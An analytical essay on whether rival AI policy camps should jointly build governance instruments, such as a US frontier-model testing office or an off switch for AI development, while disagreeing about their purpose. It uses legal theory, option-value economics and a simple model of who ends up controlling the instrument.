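# Is it wise to build shared AI governance instruments while leaving disagreement about their purpose unsettled?

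## What does it mean to agree on an AI governance instrument but not on its purpose?

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, public bodies and technical controls. One common tool is a government office that tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The United States runs one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Its current name is the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The present administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

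People who want different things from AI can all support such an office. A halt advocate supports it because a government cannot stop AI development it cannot see, and would want an alarming test result to trigger a ban on training anything stronger. A safety advocate who accepts AI development wants an outside check on the companies' own tests. After a bad result, she would want the developer to fix the model before release or delay the release. An accelerationist prefers one federal tester to fifty state regulators. He hopes that good results will reassure customers, and would not require developers to act on bad ones. A security hawk wants to know what Chinese models can do and what American ones could do to an enemy, and would classify the interesting results and send them to the military and the intelligence agencies.

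These four are composites, but a real coalition like theirs asked senators in April 2024 to fund NIST's work on AI, including the new institute. It included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants frontier development halted, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon, OpenAI and the defence contractor Palantir. Two years later the House science committee voted unanimously to write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee put off deciding how much money the office should get.

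An *instrument* is a law, power, body or technical system used to govern AI, such as the office or export controls on chips. An instrument can add *capacity*, meaning the staff, information, legal authority and technical means that let a government act on AI. *Ends* are what a party ultimately wants from AI governance, such as a halt, safe development, faster development or national advantage. A *camp* is a group of advocates who share ends. Camps practise *deferral* when they adopt an instrument together and leave their disagreement about its purpose for later. The *holder* is whoever controls the instrument when it is used, and may be someone few of the founders had in mind. In November 2026, for example, staff of the American office were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

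### The camps and their ends

**Halt advocates** think that nobody yet knows how to build very advanced AI safely. MIRI's researchers compared four ways the world might respond to it and found only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that scenario, described in MIRI's *Summary*, humanity builds an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The halt would last until development can proceed without the risks that halt advocates fear, so it would not formally be permanent.

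**Safety advocates who accept development** want control over its speed and conditions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level, and gives reducing existential risk as its main reason. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition for tools to pace development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The petition, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says society "may need the option to buy time", which someone can endorse without having decided when to use that option.

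**Accelerationists** see restraint as the main danger. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, quote a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists existential risk, tech ethics and social responsibility under "The Enemy". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta takes a milder position. According to Axios, he argues that widely available "personal superintelligence" protects people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Some who favour growth still want a strong testing office. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants faster defensive and commercial uses of AI, but also a budget of at least $84 million a year for the office.

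**Security hawks** want their country ahead of its rivals and dangerous abilities out of enemy hands. Much of CAISSI's official mission would suit them, including assessing adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. An executive order of June 2026 goes further by setting up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking any outside check.

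**AI ethics advocates** start from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and the miserable working conditions of many data labellers. Arnold and Toner report that this camp dismisses extinction fears as "end-of-days hype", or as a trick companies use to distract from their present products. CAISI, the American office, currently offers the camp little. Its page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on, and doesn't mention discrimination or labour conditions.

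Many people share views with more than one of these camps. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his researchers had helped shape the pacing petition, and Axios reports that he has discussed with the White House how to preserve the government's option to slow development. OpenAI also backs investment in open AI models, a priority for accelerationists.

### Agreement without a shared theory

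The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges on the same court often disagree about what liberty or equality requires, but they still have to decide the case. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that well-functioning legal systems handle this by seeking agreement on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, while leaving fundamental principles open. When people cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein's 1994 Harvard lectures, gives the example of protecting endangered species. People can vote for the same statute because they think humans owe duties to nature, because they care about stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements were convenient, and also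 that people show each other respect when they leave each other's deepest commitments alone.

John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is nearly the opposite of the agreement among Sunstein's judges, who agree on particulars and leave abstract principles unsettled. Rawls hoped that Kantians, utilitarians and others could each endorse the same abstract principles of justice from within their own doctrines, even while they disagreed about particulars. International AI policy is closer to Rawls's pattern. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a review of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. The review found that the documents largely shared the same goals for governance (accountability, data protection, help for workers) but differed on the mechanisms. The backers of a testing office, by contrast, agree on the mechanism but not on what it should achieve.

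In a plain compromise, each side gives up something it wanted and would take it back if it could, whereas the parties to an incompletely theorized agreement all think the result is right, each for its own reasons. Real bills mix the two. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would put existing federal AI programmes, including the testing office, into statute. It would also override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Several camps want the office anyway, but for those who value the state laws, the override looks like a concession made in return.

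Sunstein's concept fits AI instruments imperfectly. He was mainly interested in court judgments, which name a winner and largely end the matter, whereas a testing office goes on acting for years. Sunstein himself noticed this difficulty with regulatory agencies, which legislators can often create only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable". People who were not parties to the agreement then decide what those words mean. Similarly, the backers of a testing office agree on something specific, founding and funding a body, but this creates a general ability that somebody else will put to use.

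### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They worried about a split between people who study AI's present harms and people who study its long-term dangers, so they looked at how earlier communities of experts had fared. Nanotechnologists quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and their field came to be caricatured as two irreconcilable sides. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to an agreed set of policy goals and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty.

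An incompletely theorized agreement makes sense, on their account, under two conditions: the underlying dispute looks intractable, at least for now, and some shared practical problem is urgent. They expected four benefits:

- less public confusion about AI
- an expert community that brings policymakers integrated proposals
- rules with a longer shelf life, because they neither assume further advances in AI nor become obsolete when advances come
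- policy better suited to a technology that raises similar problems in fields as far apart as health care and the military

Stix and Maas acknowledge three dangers in such an agreement. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where it stops, and a new question may break it without warning. It is also a stopgap, and two communities that rush to agree on policy X may cut off the conversation that would have led both of them to prefer policy Y. Finally, the parties may converge on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides their disagreement. Stix and Maas call this a worst-of-both-worlds outcome, and to avoid it they recommend keeping to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests. They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes urgency and intractability, and that others might contest both.

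The argument is persuasive for the two communities Stix and Maas had in mind, since both wanted AI policy to be responsible and ethical. It is harder to extend to accelerationists and security hawks. Concreteness also helps less than Stix and Maas suggest. An office that runs tests X, Y and Z is very concrete, but its four backers would still do incompatible things with the results. Stix and Maas mention that special interests may capture institutions, but they treat this as a topic the two communities could research together rather than as a cost of agreeing.

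### A shared list, two years on

Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote for a Washington audience. They complained that "doomers" and "ethicists" were so busy fighting each other that they were leaving tech lobbyists unopposed. They proposed six measures that each side could support for its own reasons: expertise inside government, better measurement of AI systems, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure requirements and clear liability for harm.

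By late 2026 the first two exist in practice. According to NIST, the testing office evaluates models, including the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift" (roughly, how much AI adds to what a person can do) is open for comment until February 2027. The office is short of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it, Roll Call reports.

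Audits are still mostly a promise. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Arnold and Toner had wanted more, including a public body to supervise the auditors.

The House science committee approved a bill for a voluntary NIST programme to record AI flaws, which is much weaker than the public incident-tracking system with investigatory powers that Arnold and Toner had in mind. States have acted first on disclosure, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on their frontier safety laws. The federal government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it to the public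 by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Federal liability is still a proposal. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

Testing and measurement, which commit nobody to a purpose, have gone furthest, while liability, which decides in advance who pays, has hardly advanced. This pattern is suggestive, though six items prove little. Industry resistance probably explains much of it, but industry does not resist everything on the list. OpenAI also wants the testing office strengthened as the main federal institution for frontier safety. Arnold and Toner hoped two camps would ally against the companies, but the alliance behind the testing office includes companies, and its members' goals differ much more than those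 of the two camps.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about ends

The camps disagree partly about facts. Nobody knows how much faster AI will improve once AI systems do most of the research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay in favour of preparing now, reports evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but says it is less clear how much this will speed up capabilities or create severe risks. Evidence can narrow that kind of dispute, and a testing office would supply some of it. The argument that shared capacity keeps future choices open relies heavily on cases like this.

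Other disagreements would survive any amount of evidence. Suppose the office finds that a new model can do the work of a senior AI researcher, and all four backers believe the finding. The halt advocate wants training stopped, the safety advocate wants conditions on the next step, the accelerationist wants the model on sale, and the security hawk wants it in a government data centre. More testing would not settle who is right, just as better crime statistics would not have settled how much punishment each crime deserves. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, on why the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines never worked out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said it couldn't, because if you ask your friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, their lists will not match.

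In practice, disagreements about facts and disagreements about ends are hard to separate. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt once development could proceed safely, so halt advocates and safety advocates may differ mostly about how dangerous the next systems are and how soon anyone could make them safe. But a hawk who wants his country to have the most powerful AI first and a halt advocate who wants no country to have it differ about ends. Even factual disputes can be hard to settle, because people disagree about what counts as evidence. Stix and Maas give the example of failures in present-day systems, which some researchers see as small-scale versions of later problems and others consider poor evidence for predictions.

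A group that thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts has good reason to build the office and wait for results. If a group thinks the disagreement is about goals, waiting gives both it and its rivals more time. Either group could instead insist on settling the purpose first, build something of its own, or oppose building anything. When is leaving the purpose unsettled better than these alternatives, and for whom?

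## What is the case that shared capacity keeps future choices open?

The main argument for building first and settling the purpose later comes from environmental economics. Two papers examined how to decide whether to take an irreversible step before better information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

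A planner might average the forest's possible values and build the road if its benefits are greater. Henry proved that planners who work this way make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. They overlook that a government that keeps the forest can still build the road later, if few people turn out to value the trees, but can't undo the decision to fell it.

### The value of waiting to learn

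Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) sets out the argument with a two-period model. In the first period, a government either preserves a piece of land or develops it. Developing it leaves no choice for the second period. If the government preserves the land, it chooses again in the second period, after learning θ, the unknown that determines what the land is worth.

Let *u* be the benefit of preserving the land in period one. Let P(θ) and D(θ) be the benefits, in period two, of continuing to preserve it and of developing it then. E means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Waiting is then worth

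- with learning: *u* + E[max{P(θ), D(θ)}]
- without learning: *u* + max{E[P(θ)], E[D(θ)]}

A government that learns θ can pick the better action for each value, while one that doesn't has to pick a single action for all of them. The difference between the two sums is the *quasi-option value*. This value is never negative, because a government can ignore what it learns, and it is positive only if some possible discovery would change the decision.

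Developing now makes sense only if it is worth more than waiting and learning before deciding. The usual cost-benefit test compares developing now with never developing, so it leaves out the value of learning and the value of being able to develop later even without learning anything new. Traeger shows that a project should go ahead at once only if its net benefit exceeds the sum of these two values. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly concluded that a firm should invest only when deferring would cost more than the value of the information it expects to gain by waiting.

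According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Disputes about how dangerous AI is can meet all three conditions, unlike disputes about goals, which evidence can't settle.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government must choose between a strict AI rule today and waiting to see whether AI is dangerous. All the numbers here are illustrative. The probability that AI proves dangerous is 0.3. A strict rule today is worth +100 if AI proves dangerous, because the rule prevents a disaster, and −60 if AI proves harmless, because the rule blocks useful technology. If the government waits without building capacity, it can manage only a crude response to dangerous AI, worth 40. If it waits and spends 2 on capacity, it can manage a good response, worth 100. If AI proves harmless, a government that waited does nothing, whether or not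 it built capacity.

| Policy | AI dangerous (0.3) | AI harmless (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule today | +100 | −60 | −12 |
| Wait without capacity | +40 | 0 | 12 |
| Build capacity and wait | +98 | −2 | 28 |

Capacity is worth 18 before its cost and 16 after. Both waiting governments find out whether AI is dangerous, but only the one with capacity can respond well. If a waiting government learned nothing, its best choice would be to do nothing, which is worth 0. This assumes that a crude response, like the strict rule, loses on average when nobody knows whether AI is dangerous. So the quasi-option value is 12 without capacity and 30 with it.

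People with very different fears can accept this reasoning. Building capacity adds 60 to the outcome if AI is dangerous and subtracts 2 whether or not it is, so it is worthwhile to anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 3%. An accelerationist who puts it at 2% would decline. For a halt advocate who puts it at 90%, the expected value is 36 for waiting without capacity, 84 for a strict rule today, and 88 for building capacity. Even she should prefer capacity to an immediate rule, but only because the example assumes that a response tomorrow works as well as a rule today.

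The example also gives everyone the same payoffs. That fits a disagreement about how likely danger is, but it leaves out disagreement about goals and the risk that a rival will use the capacity.

### Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality"

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, make a similar argument without the formulas. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

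1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. There is profound uncertainty about what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
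4. Building the capacity to govern it will take years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

They then recommend measures that they think would cost companies very little:

- duties to publish some information about AI models and to report more sensitive details to a government agency, with audits to follow
- legal protection for employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even where their company has broken no law
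- secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied governments
- flexible rules, such as "if-then" commitments that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, and legal definitions that an agency can update
- more testing of models, by government and by independent organisations
- standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system
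- better pay and faster hiring for technical experts, and perhaps a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies

They would also have Congress wait to override state AI laws until it has settled on a federal approach.

The reporting duty shows how light they expect the burden to be. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, shows why they want flexible definitions. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass another bill.

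Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for leaving AI to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing polluted air. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and they expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be just as important. They think people who want no regulation at all usually assume, perhaps tacitly, that AI will never become that powerful. If it does, a government that hasn't prepared may regulate harshly and badly.

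Winter and Bullock are harder on the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form bans an activity until someone proves it safe. That would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future and ignore the harm that regulation can do. Some scholars defend precaution on the grounds that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would probably continue the research anyway, and that AI might also prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They then rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. A halt advocate is unlikely to accept this, since she thinks advanced AI, unlike earlier technologies, may escape human control.

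They also reject attempts to predict the technology's course and regulate in advance, arguing that governments have a poor record at this. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, for example, and the spread of personal computers soon made most of that law obsolete. They add that regulations are hard to change once adopted, so a bad AI law would be hard to reverse.

Winter and Bullock argue that readers who want stricter measures should support the capacity and keep campaigning for more, because a moratorium on building data centres or a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock (2026) argues to libertarians that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly. A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably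 outweigh its risks. The April essay omits it, which makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept.

Winter and Bullock's best example is two writers who want nearly opposite things. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over the development of the most powerful AI in a kind of Manhattan Project. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid centralised and secretive development by building technologies that favour defence. Winter and Bullock argue that both should want a well-informed, well-staffed government. Such a government would do a better job if it did take over, and it would be less likely to feel forced into a takeover if it had other ways to respond to a crisis.

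Each of these claims is plausible, but the information and staff that would let a government manage without a takeover would also make a takeover easier. Whether Buterin benefits depends on what the government then chooses. For someone who wants stricter measures, the argument also requires that capacity not replace those measures. A halt advocate who thinks a testing office will make Congress feel it has dealt with AI could accept all four assumptions and still consistently oppose the office.

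### Is almost any public expense worthwhile?

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should put "almost unlimited" money and effort, and as much political capital as it takes, into keeping options open. They argue that because so much is at stake, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending a thousand times over, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, quotes a milder version, with "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited", and agrees with all their recommendations.

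This is convincing as a claim about money at today's scale. The American testing office has a budget of at most $10 million, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, by Winter and Bullock's estimate. Even a modest chance of a second industrial revolution would easily justify spending several times that much, without relying on the word "unlimited".

The 95% example assumes that money which doesn't help does no harm. If a measure has a 5% chance of doing great good and a 5% chance of doing equally great harm, its expected value is zero even before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock partly guard against this, since they would ignore the cost only of measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but most of the disagreement is about which measures those are.

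They treat harm to innovation as the only other cost large enough to matter. There are several more candidates:

- **Political capital.** Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A campaign to fund a testing office uses up legislators' time and favours that could have gone to liability rules or a treaty. Political capital is therefore nothing like money, which a government can borrow.
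- **Skilled people.** Private companies can pay experts orders of magnitude more than governments do. An expert who joins a testing office also leaves other work undone, perhaps research on making AI safe.
- **False reassurance.** A well-funded office may persuade the public that someone has AI under control when nobody has. The accelerationist who wants test results to reassure customers would welcome some of this effect, and the halt advocate would count it as a serious cost.
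- **Better excuses.** Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that when agencies' incentives stay the same, greater capacity may bring better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. He is writing about agencies that use AI in their own work, but the worry applies equally to agencies that hire more analysts.
- **Public control.** Winter and Bullock acknowledge this cost when they answer objections. An agency that can rewrite its rules quickly, without inviting public comment, keeps more options open for officials and leaves the public with less say.
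- **Growing powers.** Winter and Bullock say that their measures, such as reporting and hiring, don't lend themselves to abuse. Clark doubts this, because a determined government can often turn an authority into something much more forceful than its drafters imagined.

Building capacity may still be worthwhile despite these harms. In the calculation above, capacity was worth 18 and required an investment of 2, so it would still be worth building if the hidden harms came to 10, but not if they came to 20. Higher stakes don't settle the matter either, because they also increase the damage from false reassurance and misused powers.

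### MIRI's off switch

Halt advocates make the same kind of argument for building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, calls for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to do this. Controls on specialised chips would be an important part.

Barnett and Scher advocate a halt, but they argue that people who don't want one should support the off switch too, because it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. They also argue that the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism and threats to international stability. Like Winter and Bullock, they stress lead times. In its summary of the agenda, MIRI says the infrastructure could take years to build and recommends starting with it if a halt is not yet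 politically feasible.

MIRI's Malo Bourgon made this case to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He conceded that the political will for an agreement to stop advancing frontier AI doesn't exist, but said the world should now build the capability to stop, "to have the option". He also admitted that "branding is hard", since an off switch would restrict very powerful general systems heading towards superintelligence rather than shut down all AI.

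Winter and Bullock are waiting to learn what AI will do and what risks it will bring. Barnett and Scher think they already know enough to justify a halt, so they are mainly waiting for other people to agree. In Arrow and Fisher's sense, an option has value to someone because new information might change how she uses it. Someone who would call for a halt whatever the next round of tests found would still value the off switch highly, but as a step in a plan rather than as an option. Evidence still matters to Barnett and Scher later, in deciding whether to lift the halt.

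The same off switch can still keep a choice open for a government that hasn't made up its mind. If a senator would vote for a halt after one set of test results and against it after another, she benefits from being able to do either. The designers' intentions may influence what gets built, but they don't remove that benefit. Carrying on is already possible and the switch only adds the choice of stopping, so someone who is sure he will never want to stop gains nothing from it.

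A practical test is to ask each backer what finding would persuade them to leave the capacity unused. If a backer can't name one, the others should treat that support as a bid for a particular outcome and consider how likely the backer is to get it. The question also applies to Winter and Bullock, whose third assumption is that some oversight is inevitable. They therefore expect governments to use at least part of the capacity, and an accelerationist who rejects that assumption has less reason to help build it.

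Governments don't always rush to use what they have built. Britain has one of the world's best-funded testing institutes, but in autumn 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was resisting growing pressure for a law on frontier AI. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports him saying he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain has effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and British copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. An accelerationist might find this restraint comforting, but a safety advocate would take it as a warning that a government can keep its options open for years without deciding when it would use them.

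### When waiting closes options

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the land stays as it is while the government waits, but AI companies keep building more powerful systems while governments prepare. Whether waiting preserves choices therefore depends on which step is irreversible. If the main danger is a bad law that nobody can repeal, holding off on regulation keeps options open, as Winter and Bullock argue. A halt preserves more options if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, and in that case Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument supports MIRI's position. But during a halt, people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and those deaths would be irreversible too.

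The standard conclusion that irreversibility calls for caution holds for all-or-nothing choices, but often fails when a government can choose how much to do. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that if the costs of acting change over time, the best policy today may be larger than the one a short-sighted planner would choose. A government that expects AI controls to become more expensive may therefore have reason to do more now.

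The illustrative calculation changes if some of the damage is done by the time the government knows AI is dangerous, so that even a good response is worth only 80. For someone who puts the danger at 30%, building capacity is still best, at 22. For the halt advocate, who puts it at 90%, capacity is now worth 70 and a strict rule today is worth 84. She still prefers capacity to waiting without it, so she can join the coalition if a rule is out of reach, but joining is a mistake if it means giving up a real chance of getting the rule.

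Some options could disappear within a few years. MIRI considers chip controls promising because the supply chain is brittle, but warns that they will be much less promising if the chain expands before governments act. Changes in training methods could also limit what governments can do. Clark describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connection speeds that existing networks between data centres can provide. That model is small by frontier standards, but if developers can spread large training runs over many sites, governments will find it harder to monitor training by watching a few huge data centres.

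Stolen model weights are another example. A company that has kept its weights secure can delay releasing a dangerous model, but once a foreign government has a copy, nobody can take it back. This makes security one of the more urgent items on Winter and Bullock's list. The list doesn't include a system for tracking chips, another option that may not last.

There may be too little time to build capacity. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that preparing for it takes several. Within days of their essay, Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, argued in The Boston Globe's *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026) that it was already here. If he is right, a government that begins hiring now will be late, but that alone doesn't defeat the case for capacity. With the original numbers, spending 2 on capacity breaks even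 if it has a one-in-nine chance of being ready in time, provided the government can otherwise fall back on its crude response.

With a short deadline, deferral does harm some coalition members more than others. A halt advocate who expects uncontrollable AI within two years loses much of what she wants if her allies spend that time hiring staff and agreeing on definitions. An accelerationist in the same agreement loses very little, because development continues in the meantime.

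## Does the argument survive if a rival may end up in control?

In the illustrative calculation, the government that paid for capacity also used it, but members of a coalition cannot be sure they will control what they help fund. A safety advocate may help fund a testing office in one Congress, only for an accelerationist to run it after the next election and use its favourable results to speed up a release she would have delayed. The option to use the office is valuable to whoever controls it, and may harm her if a rival does.

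### A model of control

Suppose a camp has probability *p* of being the holder when the instrument matters. If it is, capacity brings the camp a benefit *B*, which stays at 18. If a rival is the holder, the camp suffers a harm *H*. Building costs *c* = 2 either way. The camp's expected net gain is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c*

and building pays when *p* exceeds (*H* + *c*)/(*B* + *H*).

| Harm if a rival is in control (*H*) | Chance of control above which building pays |
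|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 0.79 |

A safety advocate might put the harm from a rival controlling the testing office at 6 if an accelerationist would keep the staff but publish only the reassuring results. A harm of 18 would mean that a rival would do as much damage with the office as the advocate's own camp would do good. An accelerationist might put the harm at 60 if a halt advocate controlled MIRI's off switch, because the halt advocate could use it to shut down the work the accelerationist cares about most.

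These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but *H* clearly depends on the instrument as well as on the rival. A hostile rival could do little harm with an office that can only publish measurements. The more an instrument can compel people to do, the more confident a camp should be of controlling it before helping to build it.

### When can two camps both agree?

Suppose two camps fear each other equally. Each gives up 2, and one of them will be in control, so their probabilities of control sum to one. If they agree on those probabilities, both can expect to gain only if *H* is at most *B* − 2*c*, which is 14.

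The two camps' expected gains add up to *B* − *H* − 2*c*, because the probabilities cancel. When *H* is 18, the total is −4 whatever the odds, so at least one camp must expect to lose, and the other can't gain enough to make up for it.

Two camps might still sign such a deal if each thinks it has a 60% chance of control, because each would then expect to gain 1.6. They can't both be right, and if their chances are in fact even, each should expect to lose 2. They would be signing only because they disagree about who will govern. When *H* is 60, each side would have to put its own chance above 79% to sign. Coalition partners could check for overoptimism by writing down their own chances of control and adding them up. If the total is well above one, at least one of them is too optimistic.

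A deal can also fail when *H* is low, if one camp is much more likely to win control. With *H* at 6, a camp with an 80% chance of control gains 11.2 and its partner loses 3.2. The stronger camp can offer its partner something in return, such as another clause in the same bill, and still come out ahead. When *H* is above 14, no such offer can make the deal worthwhile for both camps, because together they lose more than they gain.

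Each camp may stand to lose a different amount if the other ends up in control. If one camp would lose only 6 under its partner's control, the partner can accept a loss of up to 30 under the first camp's control. At a loss of 30, though, the partner needs a two-in-three chance of being the one in control.

Adding members makes agreement harder because each member then has more rivals who might inherit the instrument, even though people often take a broad coalition as a sign that an instrument is safe. If four camps have equal chances of control and each regards the other three as equally bad, *H* has to be below about 3.3 for all of them to gain. In practice, some rivals are much worse than others. A halt advocate would lose far less from a safety advocate's control than from an accelerationist's.

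### Dangers that every holder would treat alike

So far it has always mattered who is in control. Let *q* be the chance that the danger turns out to be so plain that any holder would respond in the same way, giving every camp the full benefit. The expected gain becomes

*qB* + (1 − *q*)[*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*] − *c*

If *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and *H* is 18, each camp gains 7 from building, whereas it would lose 2 if *q* were 0. With even odds of control and the same *H*, building is worthwhile once *q* is just over one in nine. If *q* is 0.5, two evenly matched camps can both accept an *H* of up to 46.

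Overlap in how the camps would use an instrument therefore matters more than their agreement to create it. The House science committee's unanimous vote for the testing office is very weak evidence about *q*.

Strong evidence of danger raises *q* only if the camps' different goals call for the same response. This could happen if a model gave novices working instructions for a chemical weapon. The halt advocate, the safety advocate and the security hawk would all want the model kept off the market until the developer had fixed it, and an accelerationist who normally leaves such decisions to developers might agree.

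The calculation assumes that a rival who handles the emergency well does no harm with the office at other times. If the rival does the usual harm then, the gain falls from 7 to 2.5.

### Governments that build for their successors

Governments face the same problem when they build tax offices and courts that their opponents may inherit. Besley and Persson (2009), in *The origins of state capacity*, model these as investments whose size limits what later governments can do. For example, a government with few tax collectors can't raise much tax.

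Their model has two groups and two periods. In period one, the group in power decides how much to invest in *fiscal capacity* (the ability to collect taxes) and *legal capacity* (the ability to enforce contracts and property rights). It doesn't know which group will govern in period two or how valuable public goods will be then. The main example is defence, whose value depends on the threat of war. Any government favours its own group. When defence is valuable enough, the government taxes everyone as much as it can and spends the money on defence. Otherwise it taxes the other group as much as it can and gives the money to its own.

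This produces results close to those of the control model:

- A greater expected need for public goods, for example because war looks likelier, leads governments to invest more. This corresponds to a higher *q*.
- A government that expects to stay in power invests more, because it runs less risk that its rivals will turn the state against it. This corresponds to a higher *p*.
- Governments invest more when the political system makes them give weight to the other group's welfare, which corresponds to a lower *H*. This holds if each group's chance of governing is roughly in line with its size and wealth.

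If governments are so partisan that they never provide public goods, and they lose power often enough, neither group invests in fiscal capacity, although a planner who cared equally about everyone would always invest. A group that expects to stay in power may instead build more than that planner would. In the control model, a camp with an 80% chance of control gains 8.8 by building an instrument with an *H* of 18, while its rival loses 10.8 even though it contributes nothing to building it.

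Besley and Persson use England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 as their example of a secure government that built up its ability to tax. The Whigs dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, and taxes rose from 16% to 20% of national income. Between 1803 and 1812, during the wars against Napoleon, Britain was able to raise 36%. The Whigs who had built up the tax system were long dead by then, but many of them would probably have shared the purpose of fighting France.

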